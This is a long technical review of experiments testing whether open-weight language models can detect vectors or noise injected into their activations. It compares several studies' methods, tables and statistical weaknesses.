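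Those control questions have the same weakness as Lindsey's, since a model can be very sure that a sentence is not French. But Fornasiere and colleagues also asked questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin flipped earlier had landed on heads. These are a considerably better control than questions with a firm "no", because a bias of a few logits should show up in the answers. The rate of "yes" answers varied from model to model, and Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that a push towards "yes" does not explain the detection results.

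So yes-or-no detection can work in open models. But Llama 3.1 8B was one of three models that did poorly on it here, along with OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. Hahami and colleagues' conclusion may be right about Llama but wrong about most larger models, at least for this sort of noise.

OLMo is a case in which something like Godet's reluctance does appear. Its developers publish the weights from each stage of training, so Fornasiere and colleagues could test the model stage by stage. The base model located the noise almost perfectly, yet its yes-or-no answers were at chance with or without noise. After training on sample dialogues, "yes" became more frequent as the noise got stronger. The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and it made "yes" rarer. It did the same for the coin question. OLMo had become readier to say "no" whenever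 it was unsure, without becoming less sensitive to noise. (Preference training plays a different part for concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where detection first emerges at that stage.)

### Can a model tell dropout from Gaussian noise?

Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed one sentence and asked the models whether the perturbation was dropout or noise. According to their developers' documentation, the models had never undergone either in training. In most models, accuracy had no sensible relation to the strength of the perturbation. The most surprising result is that in two, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy rose with the strength of both perturbations.

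Qwen3-32B had a strong bias toward answering "dropout". At the weakest settings, it gave that answer on 95.8% of dropout trials and 95.6% of Gaussian noise trials, so it hardly distinguished the two. At the strongest settings, it answered "dropout" on 99.0% of dropout trials and 85.5% of noise trials, which is a real difference despite the bias. With the near-synonyms "masking" and "jitter", between which the model had no strong preference, it identified Gaussian noise correctly on up to 86.7% of trials.

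To test whether dropout happens to favour the first of any two labels, Fornasiere and colleagues kept the perturbations and changed the labels to some 50 other pairs, including X and Y, vanilla and chocolate, and Jedi and Sith. None produced the same pattern. They also taught the models with labelled examples in the prompt. Most of the models improved, and three exceeded 75% accuracy, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo stayed near chance. The two Qwen models learned less well when the labels were swapped, so that dropout was called noise. This again suggests that the correct labels already had some connection to their perturbations.

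The finding rests on two related models out of eight, and nobody has explained it. A simple classifier could surely use the activations to tell the two kinds of noise apart. It is harder to explain how a model came to connect a word it has only read about in text with an effect on its own activations that it was never trained to report. Neither being drawn to an odd sentence nor a bias towards "yes" would help a model distinguish the two kinds of noise.

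### How easily can the location be read?

Finding the altered sentence would be weaker evidence of introspection if its location were easy to read from the activations. Rubin and colleagues tested how easy it is in OLMo 3 32B. They showed the model nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one, and took the model's choice from its logits for the digits 1 to 9, so chance is 11.1%. On the same trials, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict which sentence was altered from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Half the trials used concept vectors and half used random directions. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation at that layer.

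| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Injection layer | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Very early in training, the location is already almost perfectly readable while the model's answers are at chance. By the end of base training, its answers have nearly caught up without any post-training. At 8.4 billion tokens, the gap is surely due in part to the model having seen too little text to follow the question. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo checkpoints could answer simple questions about two sentences well before they could say which one contained noise.

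The probe also has an advantage because Rubin and colleagues trained it on 288 labelled trials but gave the model no examples. That training therefore explains part of the gap between the probe and the model.

Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 of OLMo's 64 layers cut the model's score from 89.6% to 37.7%. Both layers are near the beginning, yet the model would have seemed excellent or poor at this task depending on which one was tested. Rubin and colleagues say they chose layer 0 and strength 4 for their main comparison after looking at the whole range, because the model's answers were best there, so 89.6% is best read as a peak.

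Even an untrained network carries some information about where the injection was. Before the first training step, the probe reached 37.2% with the injection at layer 0, against 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Rubin and colleagues then built three networks with random weights and gave them only the list of sentences followed by neutral text, with no question. At twice the earlier relative strength, a probe was right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Without an injection, the figures were 11.5% and 10.9%. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones even when its weights are random, so a very large injected vector affects later activations.

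However, these traces are fragile. In the random networks, a probe trained on numbered sentences fell to chance accuracy when the experimenters removed the numbering. In the same experiment on the pretrained network, the probe scored about 14% even without an injection. This flaw is unexplained, so Rubin and colleagues draw no conclusion about how training changes the spread of the signal.

They also say that a readable trace does not show that the model uses it, since a probe finds whatever information is present and the model's answer may not depend on it. Their results don't rule out introspection, but they do show that success on this task requires less than general introspection. A model need not inspect its computation in any general way to pick up a signal that a linear classifier finds in a barely trained network. The model still has to connect that signal with the question, and in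 OLMo this connection took most of pretraining to develop.

Results for random directions differ between experiments. With the injection at layer 6, OLMo located 42.8% of concept vectors and 32.6% of random ones, so much of its success did not depend on meaning. But in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), random directions as long as the concept vectors left localization below chance, which was possible because the model could also answer that nothing had been altered. The researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that the models located most reliably, and had chosen the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, so a stronger random vector might well have succeeded. Accuracy in that study also varied a good deal depending on whether the options were labelled with digits, letters or words, so a single percentage from any of these experiments is a poor guide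 to accuracy on a different prompt.

### Training small models to find the injection

Introspection fine-tuning is based on the idea that if a model's activations contain the location of an injection but the model doesn't report it, training might teach it to. Before trying this, Hahami and colleagues tested how well six models could locate an injection in a list of five sentences, where chance is 20%. At their best settings, Llama 3B located about 65% of injections and Llama 8B about 88%, while Llama 1B did no better than chance. The Gemma 4 models, from 2 to 26 billion parameters, all beat chance.

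In training, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and began the model's answer with a claim to detect an injected thought, stopping just before the sentence number. The training rewarded only the correct number. In the most successful version, the injection layer varied randomly between examples. The table gives averages over all the layers and injection strengths tested, for concepts that were not used in training.

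| Model | Which of ten sentences (chance 10%), before → after | Which injection is stronger (chance 50%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

The 1B model's gain is large, and its scores on two general benchmarks barely changed or fell by a few points. It ended up well ahead of the 8B model, which suggests that it was limited by a lack of practice at this task rather than by its size.

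The results in the second column are much less convincing. Hahami and colleagues trained the models only to find sentences, and they report that the skill carried over to comparing strengths. Their best example is a variant in which the 1B model also learned to name the concept. Its score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is about what guessing gives. The initial 30.2% is strange because a model that ignored the injections would choose the same sentence before and after the swap and score 50%. Unless the scoring was at fault, the untrained model was choosing the weaker injection more often than the stronger one. After training, accuracy reached 100% at some combination of layer and strength, so it must have been below 50% at others. The model had learned something about strength at certain settings, but it had not learned to judge strength in general.

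Some of the paper's figures also seem inconsistent. For the 8B model trained on random vectors, the main table gives 44.1% on the strength comparison, but an appendix gives 10.0%, which would be far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The untrained 3B model's best score is 100% on ten sentences in one part of the paper but 65% on five sentences in another, so the averages are a safer guide than the best scores.

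Training on random vectors hardly helped the 1B model find concepts. It reached 14.9%, compared with 60.6% after training on concept vectors. The models seem to have learned to recognise disturbances roughly like those they were trained on. If they had learned to notice any disturbance, training on random vectors should have worked nearly as well.

None of this shows whether the models introspected before the training. Fine-tuning on labelled injections is a little like fitting Rubin and colleagues' probe, except that the model gives the result in its own words. It shows that the model can learn to report the information, but not that it could already do so.

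### A fixed answer with a varying confidence

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached the most negative conclusion of this group. He tested eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, he mostly altered its existing computation instead of adding concept vectors, for example by zeroing or rescaling part of its activations. He then asked the model whether anything about its computation had changed. On sham trials, he asked the same question without having changed anything.

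He scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, the AUROC was 0.5007.

As in OLMo, the activations contained information about whether a trial was altered. A linear probe on them distinguished altered from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B (chance is 50%). Ferrara also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of alteration. It classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials correctly, with directions that were not used in training. He concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report.

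Ferrara's null result is weaker than its precision suggests. In a smaller set of trials on all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral claimed a change on about 95% of altered trials and 89% of sham trials. An answer that never varies gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whatever the model registers internally, and adding more trials only makes that 0.5 look more exact. Llama's "no" answers in Hahami and colleagues' test have the same problem, because a strong preference for one answer hides any smaller effect. Ferrara also asked where the change was, but he asked for the layer rather than the sentence, and the models declined to name one in about four out of five cases.

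When Ferrara asked Qwen2.5-7B how confident it was, its ratings showed a difference between altered and sham trials that its answers did not. Its average confidence in "no change" was 0.858 on sham trials, when that answer was correct, and 0.620 on altered trials, when it was wrong. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval roughly 0.57 to 0.72), which means that in a random pair of one altered and one sham trial, the model is less confident on the altered one about 65% of the time. This was the largest of eight estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. A second model, GLM-4-9B, showed a weaker effect that was barely distinguishable from chance.

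He reads this as a signal that affects the model's confidence but not its choice of words. That is a fair description, but the signal need not be about the alteration. Llama showed the same pattern on the Moon question, where disturbing its activations made "yes" more likely relative to "no", but "no" remained the answer. Damage to the activations might lower Qwen's confidence in anything it says. Testing this would require making the same alterations and asking Qwen how confident it is that the Moon is not made of cheese.

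## Fourteen open-weight models: the same shift on unrelated questions

Llama 3.1 8B is one small model, so its yes-bias is weak evidence about other models. Agastya Sridharan, who studies computer science and philosophy at Harvard, made a similar comparison on fourteen open-weight models. He had posted the results on the forum LessWrong by late June 2026 as *Introspection or entropy*, under the username agastya. The models come from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo) and range in size from Gemma 1B to Qwen 235B.

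He built concept vectors for 50 nouns and injected each one at seven depths, from 14% of the way through the network to the last layer, and at five strengths, from 3.5 to 6. That makes 35 settings and 1,750 combinations of concept and setting per model.

Sridharan first ran Lindsey's test in its usual form. Some models sometimes succeeded, and he accepts that in limited cases their answers met two of Lindsey's four criteria, accuracy and causal grounding.

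His objection is about how the models arrive at those answers. He proposes that the injection first lowers the model's confidence in "no", so it sometimes answers "yes". Because the vector is still active, it then makes the injected concept the most likely word to follow "the injected thought is". He calls this second step concept leakage.

### The introspection score

To test the first step, Sridharan asked for a bare YES or NO and read the model's preference from the logits for the first token of its answer. Each question gets a number d, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", which is negative when the model leans towards "no". He then computed

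shift = d with the injection − d without it

introspection score = shift on the detection question − shift on factual questions

The detection question was "Did you detect an injected thought?" The correct answer to every factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, was "no". The score is calculated like Hahami and colleagues' net signal, so it should be clearly positive if a model notices injections.

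For example, before injection, Qwen-32B has d = −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual ones. Injection pushed the model towards "yes" on both, raising d by an average of 0.72 on the detection question and 3.55, about five times as much, on the factual ones. Its score is therefore 0.72 − 3.55 = −2.83.

Counting "yes" answers would miss most of this shift, as it would have with Llama. A push of 3 logits raises the probability of "yes" from 27% to 88% if d starts at −1, but only from 0.005% to 0.09% if it starts at −10. Godet had already reported a real case in *Introspection or confusion?*, a LessWrong post from late 2025. He injected a vector for capital letters into Mistral 22B and asked either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1+1=3. As he increased the injection strength, d rose in much the same way for both questions. But at a strength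 of about 6, the model answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so a control like Lindsey's would not have revealed a problem.

### An average of nearly zero

The mean score across all fourteen models was +0.013 logits (95% interval −0.138 to +0.163). Sridharan reads this as largely deflationary, but acknowledges that individual models had large and highly significant scores in both directions. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83.

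The narrow interval is misleading as evidence about whether open models in general can detect injections. Those four scores alone imply a standard deviation of at least 1.8 logits between models. With fourteen models, the 95% interval for the average model therefore extends at least 1 logit on either side of zero. The published interval must come from treating the many measurements within each model as independent evidence about models. The data are compatible with an average detection advantage or disadvantage of half a logit.

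The average is also a poor summary because hardly any of the models score close to it. If Qwen-1.7B really moves 4 logits further on the detection question than on factual questions, its larger relative's score of −2.83 does not cancel that out, and the large scores still need their own explanation.

### A pull towards uncertainty

Sridharan argues that injection makes confident answers less certain. He plotted each question's shift against its starting value of d and found that questions that started with a firm "no" moved furthest towards "yes". Godet had suggested the same explanation in *Introspection or confusion?*, reasoning that d is around zero on average, so a random disturbance will usually bring a very negative d closer to zero.

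In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that injection shrinks every d by the same fraction k, so that

shift = −k × starting d

In Qwen-32B, the factual questions started at −8.9 logits and moved by 3.55, so k is about 0.4. With that k, the detection question, which started at −2.4, should move by 0.96, and it moved by 0.72. Sridharan also gives starting values for two other Qwen models, and the same k predicts the right sign and roughly the right size for their scores.

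| Model | Starting d, detection | Starting d, factual | Predicted score (k = 0.4) | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | −15.5 | −17.8 | −0.92 | −0.52 |
| Qwen-14B | −25.1 | −25.5 | −0.16 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.4 | −8.9 | −2.60 | −2.83 |

So the most negative score fits the hypothesis well. It is less clear whether the most positive score, Qwen-1.7B's +4.14, does. With k = 0.4, it requires the model's detection question to start about 10 logits lower than its factual questions, which is a large difference but not an implausible one for a family in which d can start at −25. Introspection is a weak alternative explanation, because it would mean that a very small model detects injections far better than relatives up to nineteen times its size.

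If the hypothesis is true, the introspection score depends only on how firmly the model answered "no" to the two kinds of question beforehand. A negative score is then no evidence against introspection, and the mean of +0.013 depends largely on which models Sridharan included. A better test is whether the answer to the detection question shifts more than its starting value predicts. In Qwen-32B, it shifted slightly less than predicted.

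### "Was this a control trial?"

A constant bias towards "yes" and a shift towards uncertainty both make a model more likely to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". To tell them apart, Sridharan reversed the questions. The new factual questions had "yes" as the obvious answer, such as whether the Earth is round. The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", for which the correct answer after an injection is "no".

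| Explanation | Shift on "Is the Earth round?" | Shift on "Was this a control trial?" |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yes-bias | Towards yes | Towards yes |
| Pull towards uncertainty | Towards no | Away from whichever answer the model favoured |
| Noticing the injection | Little or none | Towards no |

Several models, including Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, moved strongly towards "no" on obvious truths, which a constant bias towards "yes" cannot explain. Qwen-235B moved towards "no" on both questions. Its answer about the control trial would have looked like introspection if Sridharan had not also asked about the Earth.

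Other models did not fit this pattern. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both the control-trial question and the facts. Qwen-14B became less sure of obvious truths, as the hypothesis predicts, but an injection made it much more likely to say that there had been no injection. Mistral-123B moved towards "no" on the control-trial question and towards "yes" on the facts. That is closer to what introspection predicts than to either alternative, but one such result among fourteen models with two shifts each could easily be chance.

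Sridharan suspects that mentioning a control trial confuses some models. He also finds that most of the irregularities disappear when he plots individual questions by their starting d, since both firm "yes" and firm "no" answers tend to move towards zero. This plot is his best evidence for the pull towards zero, because it covers movement in both directions.

### What the pull cannot explain

A pull towards zero can raise the probability of "yes" to 50% at most, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely at d = 0. Yet most of the models Fornasiere and colleagues tested claimed a disturbance on more than 95% of trials with the strongest Gaussian noise. Their test differed from Sridharan's, so the comparison is not exact, but a pull towards zero alone would not produce rates that high.

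Sridharan's results also conflict directly with those of Lederman and Mahowald, who tested Qwen3-235B at the same five strengths. They found that injection substantially lowered "yes" relative to "no" on simple questions with the answer "no", whereas the pull towards "yes" should have raised it. One difference is that Sridharan kept Lindsey's introduction about injected thoughts before his factual questions, while Lederman and Mahowald asked theirs without an introduction. If this difference explains the conflict, part of the shift towards "yes" comes from the introduction and does not affect every question.

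A smaller d also doesn't necessarily mean that the model's next-token prediction is less certain. The concept vector could make "oceans" by far the most likely next token and leave "yes" and "no" equally improbable. Then d would be near zero, even though almost all the probability was on one token. Sridharan calls the effect a rise in entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over all possible tokens, but he measured only "yes" and "no". He leaves measuring the full distribution and trying questions with more than two plausible answers to future work.

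Averages raise a similar problem, because a uniform loss of confidence and large shifts after only some injections can produce the same average. Qwen-32B's average on factual questions rose from −8.9 to about −5.35. The new average would be almost the same if four injections in five changed nothing and every fifth turned −8.9 into +8.9, but the model would then be as confident as before and sometimes wrong. Such an extreme mixture is unlikely, since the model would often say that the Earth is flat, but a milder one would fit the averages equally well.

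For Claude, the pull makes Lindsey's control somewhat more informative than a constant push would. Suppose Opus 4.1 had a false positive rate of 3%, the highest consistent with its 100 control trials without a false positive, and injection raised "yes" to 20%. In logits, d would shrink by 60%, from −3.5 to −1.4. The same percentage reduction on a factual question would move d from −10 to −4 and raise the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 1.8%. A constant push of 2.1 logits would raise it only to 0.04%. Lindsey saw no increase, though he could easily have missed a rise to 1.8%.

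### Effects at a few layers, strengths or concepts

Lindsey's result was strongest in a narrow band of layers, but Sridharan's scores average over the whole depth of the network. If a model had a detection advantage of 4 logits at two strengths in one layer, and none at the other 33 settings, its average score would be 0.23, too small to stand out among scores that range from −2.8 to +4.1.

In three of the Qwen models, Sridharan looked at the layers separately and found no common region where detection worked. The score peaked 28% of the way through Qwen-8B and 55% of the way through Qwen-14B. In Qwen-32B it was barely positive at an early layer and positive again at the end, where injections hardly affected the answers to either question. Stronger injections lowered the average score. In Qwen-8B, for example, it fell from −0.29 at the lowest strength to −0.84 at the highest.

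These results make a large hidden effect less likely in those three models, but do not rule out a small one. Early in Qwen-8B, the shifts on the two questions had a correlation of only 0.40, compared with 0.996 near the end. Even a high correlation would not rule out detection, because the correlation would be 1 if the detection question always moved exactly twice as far as the factual ones. Scores also varied widely by concept. On Qwen-8B, "satellites" scored +2.45 and "secrecy" scored −2.86, although "secrecy" moved the detection question by 6.3 logits, because it moved the factual questions by even more.

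A commenter on *Introspection or confusion?* found similar differences when repeating Godet's comparison on Gemma 2, using vectors made by subtracting a baseline, as Lindsey did. Answers to the detection and control questions shifted together when the injected concept was "water" but diverged when it was "sandwich". In the 27-billion-parameter version, injecting "logic" at a strength of 2 moved the answer to the detection question towards "yes", while the control question stayed below its starting value. The commenter picked these examples and did not count how often each pattern occurred, so the examples show only that an average can hide both patterns.

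Sridharan's data could settle this for his own models. He could use 25 of the 50 concepts to choose each model's best layer and strength, then measure the score at that setting on the other 25. A real effect at a few settings would still appear in the second set, while a peak due to chance would mostly disappear.

### Asking about the wrong concept

The second experiment tests whether the model's "yes" depends on which concept Sridharan injected. He told the model that he might have injected a thought about a particular word, say "oceans", and asked whether it had detected one. On matching trials he injected "oceans". On mismatched trials he injected one of the five concepts whose vectors were least similar to the "oceans" vector, such as "masquerades". The mismatch gap is the shift on matching trials minus the shift on mismatched ones.

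None of the fourteen models had a statistically significant gap. The estimates were generally close to zero, and for most models the number of concepts with a positive gap was about what chance would give. Injecting "masquerades" made the models about as likely to report a thought about oceans as injecting "oceans" did.

This is a good test of identification because the model must answer YES or NO, and a vector that only makes the word "oceans" more likely cannot produce a correct answer. The models failed this test, which supports the idea that they name the right concept in the standard test mainly because the vector is still active.

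The mismatch test is a much weaker test of detection. A model might register that something has disturbed its activations without being able to identify what. If the experimenter says that he may have injected "oceans", the sensible answer is "yes" whatever he actually injected. This model would therefore have a mismatch gap of zero, and so would a model with only a yes-bias. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the large models they studied detect injections without identifying them, and the mismatch test cannot refute this.

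Sridharan concludes that the models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, metacognitive representation and internality. He is partly right about the first, because no representation like "a thought about oceans, as opposed to masquerades" seems to have affected the answers. But this test would not detect a vaguer representation, such as "an injected thought of some kind". He is wrong about internality if he means what Lindsey means by it, which is only that the model does not infer its state from text it has already written. Here the model answers with its first token, so it has written nothing to infer from.

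The result may not carry over to Claude either. Lindsey's experiment with out-of-place words did find a concept-specific effect in Opus 4.1, though in a different task. In the comments on the post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, its author told Sridharan that the decisive experiment would be his mismatch test on Claude, which only someone at Anthropic could run. Sridharan agreed, but added that large open models have about the same false positive rate as Opus 4.1, which he considers good directional evidence. This is weak evidence, because any model that strongly tends to answer "no" will have a low false positive rate.

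### Vogel's reply

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues switch the vector off before they ask the model about it. Theia Vogel, the first author, replied in the comments that Sridharan had run a different experiment, because his code kept injecting the vector while the model answered. Vogel thinks this almost certainly caused most of the noise in Sridharan's logits. Vogel also argued that, with the vector still on, the setup could not distinguish a model that identifies the concept from one that the vector is pushing to say it.

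The second point is correct, but Sridharan was making nearly the same argument. Lindsey also kept the vector active during the answer, so concept leakage remains a serious explanation of how Claude names the concept. Vogel's objection limits how far Sridharan can generalise. If a model names a concept after the injection has stopped, an active vector cannot be supplying the word, so the second step of Sridharan's explanation does not apply.

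The reply about noise is plausible but incomplete. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that, with the vector off, answer probabilities changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer. But an increase of 3 logits from −10 would raise the probability by only 0.09 points, so this result doesn't rule out a sizeable shift in logits. On questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, probabilities changed by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they changed more than on the question about the injection. Stopping the injection early evidently does not remove every effect on unrelated questions. The remaining effects are largest where the model is unsure, which is also where a given shift in logits changes the probability most.

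Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B both with the vector active throughout the answer and with it stopped at the end of the prompt. Stopping it early made the model much less likely to name the concept but had little effect on how often it claimed to detect something. This supports Sridharan's account of naming, at least for that model. It also means that the model's "yes" does not depend on the vector still being active when it answers.

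## Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: stopping the injection early and changing the wording

Vogel objected that Sridharan's vector was still active while the model answered. Vogel's own line of work removes the vector before asking the question. The post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer open-weight model built for programming. After an injection of "cat", the model replied that there had been no injected thought, but the injection had raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. With a longer prompt, that probability reached 53%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues expanded the post into a paper that covers nine concepts and adds two larger models. The paper's latest version has more controls than the earlier ones and draws more modest conclusions.

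### Injecting into the stored first turn

As a model processes a token, each layer computes two further vectors from it, a key and a value, and stores them. At later tokens, attention looks for the stored keys that match best and fetches the corresponding values. This store is called the KV cache, and it is how earlier text affects later text. The experiment alters the store and then leaves the model alone:

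1. The experimenters add the concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processes the first message, which describes the experiment, and a scripted reply consisting of a pair of brackets.
2. They remove the vector. The altered keys and values stay in the store.
3. They send a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and they begin its answer with "The answer is".
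4. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, and compare them with the same conversation without an injection.

The nine concepts are cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. To make a vector, the experimenters use pairs of prompts, one about the concept and one about "anything", and find the main direction in which the pairs differ. They repeat this with ten random seeds.

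Oddly, the prompt says that half the trials are controls, but then says that a concept has been injected into the current message, even on control trials. Because the text is identical on both kinds of trial, it can't help the model tell them apart. But a model that relied only on that last statement would always answer "yes".

Stopping the injection early rules out two explanations. The model cannot infer the injection from strange words in its own output, because it has not written any, and it cannot be responding to a vector that is still being added to its activations.

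The vector still has effects after it is removed, however, because every token of the first turn keeps its altered keys and values, which the model uses when it processes the question. These could make the model less certain about everything. They could also affect it in roughly the same way as having just read something about bread. A trace of the injection can last without the model recognising it as foreign, and this is how Lederman and Mahowald's results on larger models differ from what the word "introspection" suggests.

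### What the added document did

Vogel raised the probability of "yes" from 0.5% to 53% by adding a document to the first message. The document contained an argument that transformers can in principle access their earlier internal states, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injecting "bread" also raised the probability of "yes", from 0.8% to 20%.

The document might help the model introspect, or at least make it less inclined to deny that it can. But it also makes the message much longer, and the vector acts on every token in it, so Vogel also tried meaningless filler text of the same length. Another comparison comes from an early version of the prompt, which mistakenly described the injection as acting only between the brackets of the scripted reply. The table gives the results for "cat", with the shifts converted to logits.

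| First message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Document on introspection | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Same document, wrong location given | 3.30% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler text | 0.020% | 4.20% | 5.4 |

Vogel compared the probabilities of "yes", 53% with the document and 4% with filler, and correctly concluded that the document does more than add length. Measured in logits, however, the injection moved the answer at least as far with filler as with the document. The probabilities differ because the document made "yes" about 3.6 logits more likely than filler did before any injection. At least for "cat", the greater length seems to explain why the injection had more effect, while the document's content made the model more likely to say "yes" even without injection.

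The result with the wrong location is harder to explain as noise. Before the injection, the model was more likely to say "yes" than with the correct location, yet the injection shifted its answer less than half as far. This is consistent with the model looking for the thought at the location given in the prompt, because there are few injected tokens between the brackets. But this is only one concept and one change of wording, and other changes of wording alter the results just as much for no obvious reason.

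In the comments on the post, Godet repeated his objection from *Introspection or confusion?* that strong steering brings the probabilities of "yes" and "no" closer together. He also suspected that Vogel had chosen the layers to get the desired result. Vogel replied that the middle third of the network was the first choice, for theoretical reasons, and that a strength of 20 is not high for this model, even if it would be for another. At a strength of 500, "yes" reached 50% for "bread" even without the document, but by then it had also reached 50% on the control questions.

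In an appendix, Vogel tried every possible range of layers, about 2,000 in all, to find the one that maximised "yes" for "cat". Injecting at layers 18 to 33 raised it to 89%. Selection alone can't account for this, because "bread", which Vogel had not used in the search, rose from 20% to 73%. An active vector at the original layers made the model say that it was thinking about cats, but this stopped at the new layers even though detection had improved. Vogel kept the original layers for that reason, but the result is evidence that detection does not depend on how strongly the vector makes the model talk about the concept.

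Godet later wrote that he had been sceptical, but that the success of his own test, in which he asked the model where the injection was, had changed his view quite a bit.

### Twenty-four prompts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four ways of asking with six choices of document. The four questions were:

- the plain question, which correctly describes injecting thoughts into the model's activity;
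- a fine-tuning question, which wrongly says that the experimenters changed the model's weights;
- a vague question, which says only that they did something to make a concept more salient;
- a poetic question, which asks whether anything is echoing or resonating.

(Earlier versions labelled the first two as the accurate and wrong "mechanism". The latest version calls them the correct and incorrect "target".)

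The first message contained either the document on introspection, filler, a poetic text about salience, or no document. The latest version adds two documents as controls. One has the same encouraging tone as the introspection document but is about growing vegetables on a balcony, and the other is a neutral history of introspection in human psychology.

With the plain question and no document, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the introspection document, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The paper summarises each prompt by its balanced accuracy:

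balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("yes" with injection) + P("no" without injection)]

With the introspection document, the probability of "no" without injection is 100 − 0.8 = 99.2%, so balanced accuracy is (39.9 + 99.2) / 2 = 69.6%. Without a document, it is (0.3 + 99.8) / 2 = 50.1%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so testing with only the plain question would have suggested that Qwen can't detect injections.

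Across the 24 prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from this near-chance level to 84%. The best prompt combined the vague question with filler text.

Balanced accuracy could vary this widely even if the model detected injections equally well with every wording. Suppose an injection always raises "yes" by 5 logits. If "yes" starts at 0.02%, it reaches only 3%, and balanced accuracy is 51%. If it starts at 0.8%, balanced accuracy is 77%. If it starts at 7.6%, it reaches 92.4%, and balanced accuracy is also 92.4%. A prompt that only makes the model somewhat less reluctant to say "yes" can therefore turn an apparent failure into an apparent success. The figures for "cat" in the table above closely resemble this pattern.

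The larger models, however, responded differently to the documents. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with the plain question and the introspection document, but other documents worked about as well, so the argument about introspection was not what mattered in this model. Its best result, 96.6%, came from the fine-tuning question with the poetic document. A "yes" to that question counts as correct, although nobody had fine-tuned the model. The model evidently responds to some effect of the injection without identifying the kind of intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion from the smaller model's similar scores on the two questions.

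In Llama-3.3-70B, the introspection document lowered balanced accuracy on the plain question from 75.2% to 37.9%. With the document, the model claimed to detect a thought on 97% of trials without an injection. The balanced accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said "yes" on only about 73% of trials with an injection, since (73 + 3) / 2 = 38, so the injection made Llama less likely to report one. Sridharan's pull towards uncertainty would have this effect, because it weakens a firm "yes" as well as a firm "no". Noticing the injection would not make "yes" less likely, and neither would a constant push towards "yes".

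### Can bias or lost confidence explain the scores?

A pull towards uncertainty can raise the rate of "yes" answers to 50% at most, so it could not produce a balanced accuracy above (50 + 100) / 2 = 75%, even if the model never said "yes" without an injection. With their best prompts, the two Qwen models score well above that. Llama's 75.2% without a document is almost exactly at the limit, so it is much weaker evidence of detection than it looks.

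Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked four sets of unrelated questions after the same injections. With the plain framing, the probability of "yes" changed as follows.

| Control questions | Example | Shift in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with a clear "no" | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 points |
| 8 with a clear "yes" | Is the Earth a planet? | Under 0.2 points |
| 6 with no clear answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | Up to 8.0 points |
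| 4 that often confuse the model | Do snakes have eyelids? | Up to 25.8 points |

With the introspection document, the injection question itself moved by 39.1 points, or about 4.4 logits. A constant push of that size would hardly show on the questions with a clear "no", but it would take an evenly balanced question from 50% to 99%. The questions with no clear answer moved by 8 points at most, so they are the ones that count against a constant yes-bias. (They are only six questions, and an average near 50% can hide some firm answers, but those answers would have to be very firm to hide a push of this size.)

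The questions with a clear "no" answer are a better test of whether the injection lowers the model's confidence in general. On the injection question, it removed about 90% of the gap between "yes" and "no". If it shrank the gap that much on every question, the probability of a "yes" that started at 0.001% would rise to more than 25%, but it rose by less than 0.2 percentage points.

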